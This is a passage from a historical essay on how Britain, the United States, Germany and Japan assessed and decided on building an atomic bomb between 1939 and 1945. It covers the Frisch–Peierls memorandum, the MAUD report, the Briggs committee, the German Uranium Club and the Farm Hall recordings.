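The Messerschmitt Me 262 jet was far faster than any Allied fighter, and Air & Space Forces Magazine blames its late arrival on Hitler, who ordered its conversion into a bomber in 1944. Later historians of the aircraft have mostly doubted this, because the engines were not ready for mass production much before then. Junkers, which made the engines, was short of nickel, chromium and cobalt and had to use inferior metals, and the combustion chambers lasted only 25 to 50 hours. Germany built about 1,400 of the aircraft,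 but they came too late, and with too little fuel and too few trained pilots, to matter. Speer later said that supporting the V-2 at the expense of an anti-aircraft missile that might have defended German cities was probably one of his most serious mistakes, though the anti-aircraft missile was unproven.

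## Britain and the United States decide on the atomic bomb, 1939–1942

In 1941 Lord Cherwell advised Churchill to build an atomic bomb, which several of the world's best physicists had recently thought hopeless. Two years later he argued that no sensible government would pay for a long-range rocket, though the bomb turned out to cost more than twice as much.

### What the doubters had in mind

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the Cambridge physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called hopes of drawing useful power from the atom "moonshine". He was thinking of the experiments of the day, in which physicists fired protons and other positively charged particles at nuclei, which are also positively charged and repel them. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a US Department of Energy history, puts the rate of direct hits at about one in a million tries. Einstein compared the method to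 shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and Bohr also thought the prospects remote.

They were right about charged particles. But Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and a neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. According to Ord, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons in the same year as Rutherford's remark, and kept it quiet because of its military uses. From 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi was splitting uranium with neutrons without knowing it, and thought he might have made new, heavier elements.

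After Hahn discovered fission, the doubts shifted to the bomb. Bohr expected the work to need "one huge factory". He also doubted the physics. Most physicists assumed that a bomb would depend on slow neutrons, which uranium-235 absorbs more readily, and Popp and colleagues report that Bohr expected such an explosion to shut itself down at a few thousand degrees. Fermi, then at Columbia University, was confident of a controlled chain reaction in a large pile of natural uranium and graphite, but the pile would be far too big for a weapon. In 1939 he saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". That May, the Paris physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, or 13 tons on more favourable assumptions. Even Einstein, when he warned Roosevelt about uranium bombs in August, imagined one so heavy that a ship would have to deliver it, according to the Churchill Archives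 Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*.

The American committee that dismissed the aircraft turbine in 1940 made the same kind of mistake. Its experts reasoned well, but they had the wrong device in mind.

### A memorandum from Birmingham

In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazi rule, were working at the University of Birmingham in the department headed by Mark Oliphant. Randall and Boot built their magnetron in Oliphant's laboratory that February. Radar was too secret for Frisch, who was legally an enemy alien, so he had time for uranium. He and Peierls calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons would need about a pound of nearly pure uranium-235.

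Frisch and Peierls wrote this up within a few days, in a technical paper and a plainer one for the people who would have to act on it. The plainer one, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), began with the expected result, an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They said they knew too little about large chemical plants to give a reliable cost, but were sure it was "not prohibitive". They named the critical size as the one number they were unsure of, and said it could be settled by separating and measuring a small amount of uranium-235.

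Frisch and Peierls said they were not competent to judge the bomb's strategic value, but they still gave the government strategic advice. They warned that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. Because no shelter would protect against it, they thought the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. They therefore urged Britain to start early, even if it never meant to attack. They asked for strict secrecy, because a rumour might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines.

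Several of their estimates were far too optimistic. The British committee that took up their work soon raised their one-pound estimate to about ten kilograms. Frisch and Peierls also thought that separating enough material would take several months in the best case, and that a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention. The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. But a minister could act on the memorandum without trusting any of these numbers, because the first step it proposed was cheap and would test the main one.

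### Six weeks in London

Oliphant passed the memorandum to Tizard (Ptak, 2008), who set up a committee to act on it (Wellcome Collection, *MAUD Committee*). The committee first met on 10 April 1940 under the physicist George Thomson, and its members included Chadwick, Blackett and Oliphant. It at first left out Frisch and Peierls because they were foreigners, but later gave them places on a technical subcommittee. Their finding had nevertheless taken only weeks to reach people who could commission research, through Oliphant and Tizard, much as radar had.

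The MAUD committee approved its report on 15 July 1941, after fifteen months of experiments and estimates. In the *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), as published by the Nuclear Museum, members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now judged that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant would cost £5 million and, on advice from the chemical company ICI, expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943. They thought the effort worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

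They also warned ministers that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. Dowding had been able to ask for a radar echo from one bomber before he released any money. For the bomb, the government would have to build most of the factory before it could learn whether the weapon worked. Only Blackett dissented. He thought the timetable too hopeful and doubted that Britain could build the plant by itself, and he was right about both.

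Cherwell put the case to Churchill at the end of August. In a minute quoted in Margaret Gowing's official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy* (1964), he wrote that the people doing the work thought the odds were ten to one on success within two years, while he would not bet more than two to one against, or even money. He still thought Britain had to go ahead, because it would be unforgivable to let Germany get there first. He recommended the project despite his doubts because he weighed the chance of failure against the consequences of a German success.

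On 30 August Churchill asked the Chiefs of Staff for their view, saying he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but should not stand in the way of improvement. HM Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945) gives his minute and their reply, which was to act at once with maximum priority. The decision came a little over six weeks after the MAUD report was approved, while a panel of the government's Scientific Advisory Committee was still reviewing it. The panel delivered its own report in late September. The National Archives' *Tube Alloys Project*, titled after the government's code name for the work, lists a copy in the same file as Cherwell's minute. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* notes that no British Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in any nuclear decision until Clement Attlee became prime minister in 1945.

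The decision went quickly because it depended on one adviser whom Churchill trusted. When the same adviser was wrong about the V-2 in 1943, Jones contradicted him in front of Churchill, but nobody did so in August 1941.

### Washington starts first

The United States had a government committee on uranium six months before Britain did. Physicists at Columbia had approached the Navy in March 1939, and the Navy asked them to keep it informed. That summer Szilard, who had moved to New York, helped Einstein write his letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August. The economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, carried the letter but did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. Within days, Roosevelt appointed Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, to chair an Advisory Committee on Uranium with one officer each from the Army and the Navy.

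According to the physicist Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, written for publication in August 1945, the committee met on 21 October 1939 and reported on 1 November, naming a bomb as one possibility. The first money, $6,000, followed in February 1940. In June a group of physicists whom Briggs had called together asked for about $140,000, but the first contract, for $40,000, was not signed until 8 November. By then, after more than a year, the committee's physicists had spent about $3,200 on materials. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects for a total of about $300,000, compared with several million dollars for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

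The committee had some excuse for the delay. The Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014) lists among its causes most Americans' wish in 1940 to stay out of the war and officials' belief that success was unlikely. Briggs's physicists were also working mainly on Fermi's pile, a possible source of power for ships, and had not considered fast neutrons.

A security measure probably slowed the work further. In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, headed by Vannevar Bush. Bush gave it more scientists and better access to money, but he also barred foreign-born scientists from membership out of deference to the Army and Navy, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Smyth writes that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that a few foreign-born physicists, chiefly Szilard, had supplied most of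 the early pressure on the government. Members still consulted some of the foreign-born scientists informally, but those who had pushed hardest were no longer on the committee.

### The report in the safe

In early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, began complaining that the work was far too slow. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, passed this on to Bush with a warning that Germany was surely making progress and that the British were ahead. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. (Smyth writes that Briggs himself had suggested one.)

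Karl's brother Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, led the review. His *Report of the Uranium Committee* mentions just two meetings, on 30 April and 5 May. On 17 May his group reported that the programme might yield radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and power for ships in three or four years. The group said a bomb would come later, certainly not before 1945. Bush wanted something useful in the coming war and was disappointed. He had engineers added to the group, and on 11 July a second report supported more research but promised no immediate applications.

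The findings Bush needed were already in Washington. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oliphant had sent the MAUD committee's results to Briggs around March 1941, four months before the final report, and heard nothing back. When he flew over in August to find out why, he found that Briggs, whom he called "inarticulate and unimpressive", had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee.

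Oliphant then went to Berkeley. He was allowed to share information only with Americans who already knew the secret, but according to the Nuclear Museum he talked to Lawrence in front of the theoretical physicist Robert Oppenheimer, not realising that Oppenheimer knew nothing of the bomb project. Lawrence took up the cause. In September he and Arthur Compton met James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had taken over Bush's research committee and had been arguing that uranium work should wait until after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), Conant now said that if such a weapon was possible the United States had to make it first, and that nothing would come of it "unless we get into it with everything we've got".

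Ord credits Oliphant and Lawrence with the American decision, but the official accounts show that a second copy of the British findings had bypassed Briggs. In July, days after the second Academy review, the research committee's London office sent Bush and Conant a draft of the MAUD report. Vice-President Henry Wallace heard about uranium research the same month. Bush therefore knew the British findings before Oliphant arrived. Conant had also seen the draft, but he remained unpersuaded until he heard the argument from American physicists he respected. Oliphant's visit probably mattered most in persuading Conant.

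Bush went to Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for a third Academy review. He summarised the British findings, estimated the cost and time, and stressed how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development, to find out whether a bomb could be built and for how much, and to come back before starting production. Roosevelt said he could find the money. Two days later he wrote to Churchill suggesting a joint effort, but the British thought they were ahead and were in no hurry to accept.

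The third review arrived on 6 November and supported the MAUD report, but with wider margins of error. The two assessments were slightly less independent than Smyth claims. The reviewers never saw the British report, but Oliphant had briefed one of them, Lawrence. On 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, Conant announced an "all out" effort to the uranium section, which Smyth notes nobody had formally consulted. Roosevelt gave his written approval in a note to Bush on 19 January 1942.

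### Two years or three

According to Ord, the American programme was stuck in a badly run, poorly funded committee for three years, half the war. He counts from October 1939 to September 1942, when Groves took charge and the project received the highest priority. The official accounts support a figure of about two years. Sachs first read Einstein's warning to Roosevelt in October 1939. Roosevelt gave Bush his instructions almost exactly two years later, and in December 1941 Bush took the work under his own supervision.

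Ord puts total spending before September 1942 at $15 million. If the government had committed only about $300,000 of that by November 1941, nearly all the rest came in the last ten months, when several research groups were racing each other and engineers were planning factories. By March 1942 Bush was telling Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944, and the president answered that time was "very much of the essence".

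Advice was blocked for only part of the two years. Until Frisch and Peierls did their calculation, nobody in Washington had a good argument for a bomb that an official could have ignored. The blockage lasted about seven months, from around March 1941, when Oliphant sent the British findings, to Roosevelt's decision in October. During those months, the official responsible for determining whether a bomb was feasible had the correct answer in his office. The delay may have been longer, since the Frisch–Peierls memorandum had also gone to Washington and had not circulated among American physicists.

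### The estimates and the bill

| Estimate | Uranium-235 needed | Cost of the plant | Bomb ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | 44 tons, or 13 | None given | None given |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | About a pound | "Not prohibitive" | No date |
| First Academy review, May 1941 | None settled | None settled | Not before 1945 |
| MAUD report, July 1941 | About 10 kg | $20 million | End of 1943 |
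| Third Academy review, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | $50–100 million | Three or four years |
| What happened | 64 kg of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb | At least $870 million | August 1945 |

The amount of uranium used in a bomb is not the same as the critical mass, and Ord notes that the Hiroshima bomb would have worked with less. The MAUD committee's estimate of the amount needed was close enough for planning, but the explosion released about four times the energy the committee had predicted.

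The committee badly underestimated the costs. Besides its forty-fold error on the plants, it allowed $1.4 million to produce each uranium bomb once the plants existed. Ord calculates that each cost about $97 million, roughly 70 times as much. Part of this gap arose because the Americans used five or six times as much uranium as the committee had assumed, so the error per kilogram was closer to twelve-fold. The committee had also judged that the separation would not be "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering", assuming that nothing entirely unforeseen went wrong. At the largest American plant, trouble with a single component helped delay the start of production until January 1945.

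The Academy's reviewers predicted the date better than the MAUD report did. Their estimate of three or four years (original at the National Security Archive), which assumed all possible effort, was right. So was the May 1941 estimate of "not before 1945," though partly by luck, because the reviewers were then still thinking of slow neutrons. The government responded to that cautious first review by appropriating $267,000. The MAUD report's date was a year and a half too early, but the report moved two governments to act.

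### Why the decision survived

By the summer of 1942, experiments had shown that the plants needed to make a bomb would have to be enormous. Churchill explained in a statement of August 1945 that Britain was fully extended in war production and within range of German bombers, so the British and American governments decided to build the plants in America. Blackett had reached the same conclusion in 1941.

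The United States could absorb a forty-fold error because its war was so expensive. The programme cost about as much as nine days of American war spending, and the country spent almost three times as much on military clothing. Workers were harder to find than money. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, and about 485,000 passed through it, one American in 250. At the plutonium plant in Hanford, Washington, so many workers left that the contractor hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work.

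It also helped that Roosevelt had approved only research and a cost estimate, so he did not have to commit to a factory until he knew more. Each later cost estimate was higher, but by then the evidence that a bomb would work was stronger and the country was at war. The Americans hedged against errors in the committee's technical judgment by pursuing several methods at once. The committee had dismissed plutonium and every method of separating uranium except one, partly because Britain was short of scientists. The plutonium route cost about a third as much as the uranium one and produced more bombs.

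Fear of a German bomb made the price matter even less. Cherwell's argument would have held at £5 million or at £200 million, as long as somebody could pay. It is harder to say what would have happened if the MAUD committee had put the true cost on the first page of its report in July 1941. Britain, at least, might well have shelved the project, and without a British report to show Roosevelt, Bush would have had only the Academy's two discouraging reviews.

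### Who was allowed to discuss it

At the October meeting Roosevelt agreed to limit discussion of general policy to himself, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* calls the five besides Roosevelt the Top Policy Group. The group had scientific advice from Bush, an engineer, and Conant, a chemist, but it excluded the physicists who were doing the work.

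According to Ord, Roosevelt deliberately kept American scientists out of policy on the bomb. Bush had told him that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon, and Roosevelt chose not to follow their example. Bush then told the American scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Bush's diaries show that he particularly wanted to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had done the most to get him his decision.

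Ord considers this a large mistake, since the scientists did much of the best early thinking about atomic policy while the politicians gave it little time. He would have commissioned written advice from the scientists, with no obligation to follow it. Roosevelt had reason to keep the circle small, since every extra adviser might leak the project to Germany, but he could have asked people who already knew the secret. Frisch and Peierls had raised civilian deaths and the value of a counter-threat in the same short memorandum in which they told Britain a bomb was possible. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been told the terms and had a chance to surrender. The petition went up through the project's chain of command to Groves, who held it until about 1 August, and Truman never saw it.

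## Germany does not build an atomic bomb, 1939–1945

Frisch and Peierls asked Britain for secrecy in March 1940 because a rumour might give a German scientist the idea of a bomb. German scientists had been writing to their government about uranium for almost a year. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, told the Army Ordnance Office, which developed the German army's weapons, that nuclear fission could produce a powerful explosive. That month two Göttingen physicists, Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle, wrote to the research ministry about fission as a source of energy. Germany was therefore warned more than three months before Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt. According to Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, Harteck later explained that there had been "no support for scientific research in those days".

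The ministry passed the letter to Abraham Esau, who ran physics at the Reich Research Council, a civilian funding body. Esau called a meeting of experts on 24 April, and they formed a working group that became known as the Uranium Club. He also began collecting equipment and obtained a ban on exporting uranium compounds. In June the physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article comparing a chain reaction in uranium to a volcanic eruption, and a national newspaper printed a simpler version in August. Flügge was describing natural uranium, which cannot explode, but few readers could have known that. Even so, no Nazi leader showed any interest until 1942.

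### The Army takes over

Army Ordnance had opened its own nuclear section in June 1939 under staff physicist Kurt Diebner. Shortly before the invasion of Poland it pushed Esau aside, called up the Göttingen physicists for military service and took their equipment. Diebner assembled a second Uranium Club in September. In January 1940 the Army also took over half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, whose Dutch director, Peter Debye, left rather than become a German citizen.

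The Club's leading theorist was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics. The Army asked him to set out the basis for using nuclear energy, and he delivered the first part of his answer in December 1939. He concluded that a reactor was possible and that an explosive would require almost pure uranium-235. In his memoirs he called this "great luck", because producing the material would take an enormous technical effort, if it was possible at all. Meyer and Schwarz point out in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (2015) that he gave many equations for a reactor and none for a bomb.

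In July 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker weakened that conclusion by arguing that a working reactor would produce a new element that could also serve as an explosive. This was in effect the plutonium route, which avoids separating isotopes. Within a year he had applied for a patent that mentioned using the element in a bomb. Mark Walker quotes the application in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), from papers returned from Russian archives in 2004.

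By then Army Ordnance had a new head. Karl Becker, the general who had brought the Uranium Club under the Army, was a trained chemist and president of the Research Council. He killed himself in April 1940 after the High Command blamed his office for ammunition shortages. His successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no ties to science, and he later gave the whole research department 13 lines in his account of the office. Erich Schumann, who headed that department, used to call the project "atomic nonsense". The discovery that might have justified a larger effort thus reached the office three months after the death of Becker, the one leader likely to follow it up, though Popp and colleagues stress that nobody knows what he intended.

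The project stayed small, with fewer than a hundred people at 22 institutes in 12 cities. The Army even drafted its own researchers, taking ten of the younger staff at the Berlin institute in 1941.

### The Army asks when

Until late 1941 Germany was winning, and its commanders did not need a new weapon. Then the advance on Moscow stalled. On 5 December Army Ordnance called in the directors of the institutes and asked for the first time when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the war. Army Ordnance was under orders to concentrate on projects that would deliver within about nine months. The next day in Washington, Conant announced the American "all out" effort.

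According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, which gives Walker's view in brief, the scientists answered that they could build atomic bombs in principle, but that it would take a great deal of resources and could not happen soon. In a progress report a week earlier, Heisenberg had written that a self-sustaining reactor was certainly possible, but he gave only vague dates and did not mention explosives.

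In February 1942 Diebner and his colleagues estimated in a report for the Army that a bomb would probably need 10 to 100 kg of explosive. The American Academy's reviewers had estimated 2 to 100 kg three months earlier, so the two governments had similar figures when they made opposite decisions. However, the Americans also had the British findings and estimates of what a bomb would cost and when it would be ready. The German report listed making an explosive as the last of three tasks, all to begin after a first reactor worked. Army Ordnance concluded that no country would win the war with nuclear weapons and handed the project back to the Research Council.

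The scientists now needed a new patron. The army had called up Harteck and Weizsäcker, and Heisenberg had to use his connections to get the orders reversed. On 26 February he gave a popular lecture in Berlin to senior officials, including the education minister, Bernhard Rust. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had politely declined to attend. Heisenberg compared neutrons to a population in which births must outnumber deaths. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, the published English version, describes uranium-235 as an explosive of "unimaginable force" that was very hard to obtain. It also mentions Weizsäcker's easier route, but gives no date or cost for a bomb.

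### The meeting with Speer

Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met the scientists on 4 June 1942, together with Field Marshal Erhard Milch of the air force and other senior officers. Heisenberg spent much of his talk on the reactor and on American competition. He mentioned explosives once, as something that might come "one day" after a reactor was running. But he warned that if the war with America lasted several more years, atomic energy might suddenly decide it.

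The evidence for what Heisenberg said about time and money comes mostly from later recollections. In a 1967 conversation with Ermenc, published in *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, he recalled that Milch had asked how long the Americans would need. The scientists replied that the Americans could not have a reactor before the end of 1942 or a bomb before the summer of 1944. Heisenberg said they deliberately made the second date early so that nobody could accuse them of failing to give warning. Among themselves they expected the bomb to take three or four years, which was right. He confirmed that they had asked for so little money that Speer found it ridiculous. About two weeks later, Speer mentioned the meeting to Hitler only in passing, because he didn't want Hitler to order a crash programme.

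| When | Who asked | The question | Answer on time | Answer on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Army Ordnance | How can nuclear energy be used? | None | None |
| December 1941 | Army Ordnance | When will weapons be ready? | Not soon | A great deal of resources |
| June 1942 | Milch | How long will the Americans need? | Not before summer 1944 | Not discussed, as far as is known |
| June 1942 | Speer | Can Germany do it, and what do you need? | Three to five years or more, by later accounts | A small sum, for the reactor |

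Sources disagree about which decision was the turning point. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* calls the June meeting decisive. German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)* dates the end of the project to June, after the scientists told Speer that a bomb would take at least three to five years. Walker's PBS summary puts the turning point in the previous winter, when the Army asked its question and acted on the answer.

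The winter seems the better date for the decision. By June the Army had already concluded that a bomb would come too late, and Speer heard nothing that contradicted this. But the Army could give up only its own small programme, and Speer could still have ordered a new, far larger one. His meeting was the last time a minister with that power seriously considered the question.

### Farm Hall

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with microphones in the walls. Nine of them had worked on uranium. When Diebner wondered aloud whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed at the idea.

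The scientists believed they were ahead. In June, before they reached England, Heisenberg had asked to explain their latest theories to British and American colleagues. On the evening of 6 August they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg asked whether the announcement mentioned uranium and, when told it did not, attributed the story to "some dilettante in America". He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, objected that Heisenberg had once told him a bomb needed very little of it. The scientists accepted the report after hearing the nine o'clock news.

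They then argued about why Germany had no bomb. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to tell the government to employ 120,000 men on it. Weizsäcker said the physicists "didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn did not believe him, and the physicist Erich Bagge told Diebner that the claim was absurd, at least about some of them. In a joint statement drafted within days, the older members wrote that by the end of 1941 they had found that nuclear energy could drive machines, but that Germany did not seem to have the technical means to make a bomb.

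The recordings are valuable because most other German testimony came later and could have been self-serving, as The New York Review of Books noted when Britain released the transcripts in 1992. But they have serious limits. The listeners kept only what looked useful to intelligence and reused the disks, so no complete record exists. The speakers were in shock and knew almost nothing about the American bomb. Heisenberg's figure of 120,000 men probably came from the radio's description of the American workforce, since nobody in Germany had worked out such a number in 1942. From about the second day, the scientists were preparing what they would say in public.

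The first few hours are therefore the best evidence, and they clearly show that these men had thought an American bomb impossible during the war. They are much weaker evidence of what Heisenberg understood about bombs in 1942. His estimate of "tons" fits badly with the 10 to 100 kg in the Army's report, and just over a week after Hiroshima he gave his colleagues a far smaller figure in a lecture.

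### Did the scientists misunderstand the bomb?

In his 1998 book on Heisenberg, the historian Paul Lawrence Rose took the estimate of tons literally. He argued that Heisenberg had greatly overestimated the critical mass since 1940 and would certainly have built a bomb if he had known how. Several physicists who worked on the American bomb partly agreed. Popp and de Klerk count Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls among the experts who concluded that even the basic problems of a bomb were unknown in Germany. The February 1942 report supports them on one point, because it misses the fact that a bomb depends on fast neutrons, the idea behind Frisch and Peierls's case.

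Meyer and Schwarz reject Rose's reading. They argue that he misread a ratio in the 1939 paper and treated a rough illustration, which Heisenberg had used to explain the bomb to Hahn in 1945, as evidence of what Heisenberg thought throughout the war. Heisenberg's lecture of February 1942 also counts against Rose's reading. David Cassidy, Heisenberg's biographer, judges the lecture accurate about bomb physics in all essentials "as far as it goes".

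But that qualification matters because the lecture was limited. Meyer and Schwarz think Heisenberg could easily have made a rough estimate like Frisch and Peierls's, which would have suggested that a bomb might be feasible. He seems never to have done so during the war. Rose may therefore have been wrong about the particular error but still right that German officials had no sound account of a bomb.

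### Did they hold back?

The journalist Thomas Powers argued the reverse in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), claiming that Heisenberg "killed" the bomb project rather than merely standing aside from it. Powers relied partly on an April 1941 letter to Lyman Briggs from Rudolf Ladenburg, a physicist in exile in America. It passed on a message from Berlin that many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, who was trying to delay the work for fear of the consequences. Heisenberg's own 1967 account also supports Powers. He said that his small request to Speer was deliberate and that "we definitely did not want to get into this bomb business". According to Popp and de Klerk, when Heisenberg met Speer to make that request, Speer offered to build cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that nuclear physicists needed, as large as the American ones. Heisenberg declined, saying that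 Germany lacked the experience. Popp and de Klerk call that answer nonsensical because at least one of his colleagues had trained at Berkeley.

Walker replies that the documents record Heisenberg's wartime work in detail and show no delay. He does find signs of ambivalence. After August 1941 the word "bomb" almost disappears from the Berlin institute's official papers, and in a 1943 lecture to the air force's research academy Heisenberg did not mention explosives. But on a visit to the occupied Netherlands that year he told a colleague that a Europe under Germany might be a lesser evil than one under Russia.

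Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 is weak evidence of his intentions. Heisenberg later said he wanted to ask whether physicists everywhere might agree not to build such weapons. Bohr remembered that Heisenberg was confident of German victory, but did not remember him mentioning any effort to prevent a German bomb. Bohr's account survives in unsent drafts written at least sixteen years later. Klaus Gottstein, a physicist who knew Heisenberg, thinks Heisenberg spoke too guardedly, for fear of the Gestapo, and that Bohr broke off the conversation before Heisenberg reached his point.

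Gottstein blames the story of moral refusal on the journalist Robert Jungk, whose 1956 book presented Heisenberg's relief as a secret plan. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler, but Jungk printed only the friendly parts of the letter in the Danish edition, which Bohr read. In 1957 Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and sixteen others publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons for West Germany, and the Deutsches Museum notes that this made Jungk's version more plausible. Heisenberg told Ermenc that he "wouldn't like to idealize" his motives, because the scientists had also feared for their own safety. Esau had warned them that they would be "lost" if they promised a bomb and still had none two years later.

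This makes Powers's claim hard to defend, but some of the restraint was probably real. A scientist who wanted a quiet reactor project, feared the penalty for failure and sincerely thought a bomb was years away had good reason to tell Speer so and ask for little.

### Walker against Popp

Walker has defended a middle position for decades. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), he argued that the project was a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. In his view, Army Ordnance then reasonably decided to continue the work in laboratories rather than build an industry, and the scientists neither resisted Hitler nor pushed as hard as they could have.

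The German physicist Manfred Popp began disputing this account in 2016. Popp and colleagues now argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and nobody in authority asked for one, so officials never had a basis for a large commitment. Their main evidence is the February 1942 report. Its introduction and conclusion praise the new element as a future explosive, but the technical chapters, which draw on about 140 secret papers, show that nobody had worked on it in the year and a half since Weizsäcker's discovery. Nobody had worked on the physics of an explosion either.

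In 2023 Popp and de Klerk had gone further. They listed a dozen oddities that all slowed the work. For example, the researchers were always short of uranium, even though Germany had seized hundreds of tons of uranium compounds from Belgium. They concluded that this could not be a coincidence and that Heisenberg, and perhaps Army Ordnance as well, had avoided visible success to keep politicians from taking an interest. They admitted that they could not prove it, because the office's internal papers are lost. The inference is weak because an office that thought the project irrelevant would have denied it resources in much the same way as an office that feared it, and Leeb's indifference is well documented. The 2026 paper leaves the physicists' motives open.

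The remaining dispute is partly about words. Walker writes that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on the meaning of "try". In his account, the state never made an industrial effort, but the scientists did what they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but sharply reject the claim about the scientists. The word "failure" is also disputed. In his review of Walker's book, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025), Cameron Reed, one of Popp's co-authors, asked why the German programme "failed so spectacularly". A year later he signed a paper saying that it had not failed.

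Popp and colleagues make the stronger case about what was missing. A weapons programme should leave some trace of people working on the weapon, and before 1942 there is hardly any beyond Weizsäcker's patent application. According to the PBS account, a small group under Diebner tested some kind of nuclear device in the last months of the war, but it is unclear whether any nuclear reaction took place. Walker's case is stronger on the decision, where Popp and colleagues agree that the Army's restraint was reasonable.

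The German case fits badly with the idea that states make such errors because advice fails to reach their leaders. Heisenberg spoke to ministers and generals in person, but nobody in Germany had worked out the right answer. In the United States, Briggs had it and did not pass it on.

### Was it a misjudgment?

A German project started in 1942 could not have produced an atomic bomb before the war in Europe ended. Roosevelt approved the American bomb project in writing in January 1942, and the first American test followed 42 months later. At the same pace, a German project begun in February 1942 would have had a bomb in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Germany could not have kept that pace, because its economy was much smaller and its factories were within reach of Allied bombers.

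Popp and colleagues think that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb at any date, because the American one took two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and workers. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had begun a determined, well-coordinated project by about the middle of 1940, though they rate the chance of success as very low. Time was a much bigger obstacle than money. Germany could perhaps have afforded a smaller version of the American plutonium plant, which cost roughly half as much as the V-2. But in the summer of 1940, when the project would have had to start, Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for such a weapon.

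Heisenberg later called the decision not to build a bomb "very sensible" and said it would have been sensible for the Americans too, since they would have beaten Germany sooner with more aircraft and tanks. He exaggerated, because the bomb was a small part of American war spending. Germany did have good reason to put conventional weapons first, but its leaders applied that reasoning selectively. The army expected results from uranium within nine months, yet it kept paying for a rocket that did not reach London until September 1944.

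The Army was right that Germany could not have a bomb in time, but it reached that conclusion without seriously estimating what a bomb would take. Its claim that no country would win the war with nuclear weapons was much riskier. That claim held for the war in Europe, but Germany surrendered only about ten weeks before the first American test.

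## Japanese and Soviet judgments about the bomb, 1940–1945

In early 1942 the German army concluded that no country would win the war with nuclear weapons. A year later, physicists advising the Japanese navy reached almost the same conclusion. The Soviet leadership had the British findings by then, yet until August 1945 it gave work on the bomb only modest support. None of the three countries had a bomb when the war ended, but the Soviet Union had far better evidence than Germany or Japan that one was possible.

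### A conversation on a train

The Japanese army's project began with a chance meeting on a Tokyo commuter train in the summer of 1940 between Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, who ran the army's research institute for aviation technology, and the physicist Yoshio Nishina. Nishina had spent five years with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, and in 1937 he had completed the first cyclotron outside the United States at Riken, a Tokyo research institute. Masakatsu Yamazaki's *日本における戦時核開発と原爆投下の衝撃*, a history that draws on the wartime projects' own papers, cites Yasuda's later recollection that Nishina said he was ready to begin experiments towards an atomic bomb and seemed rather eager.

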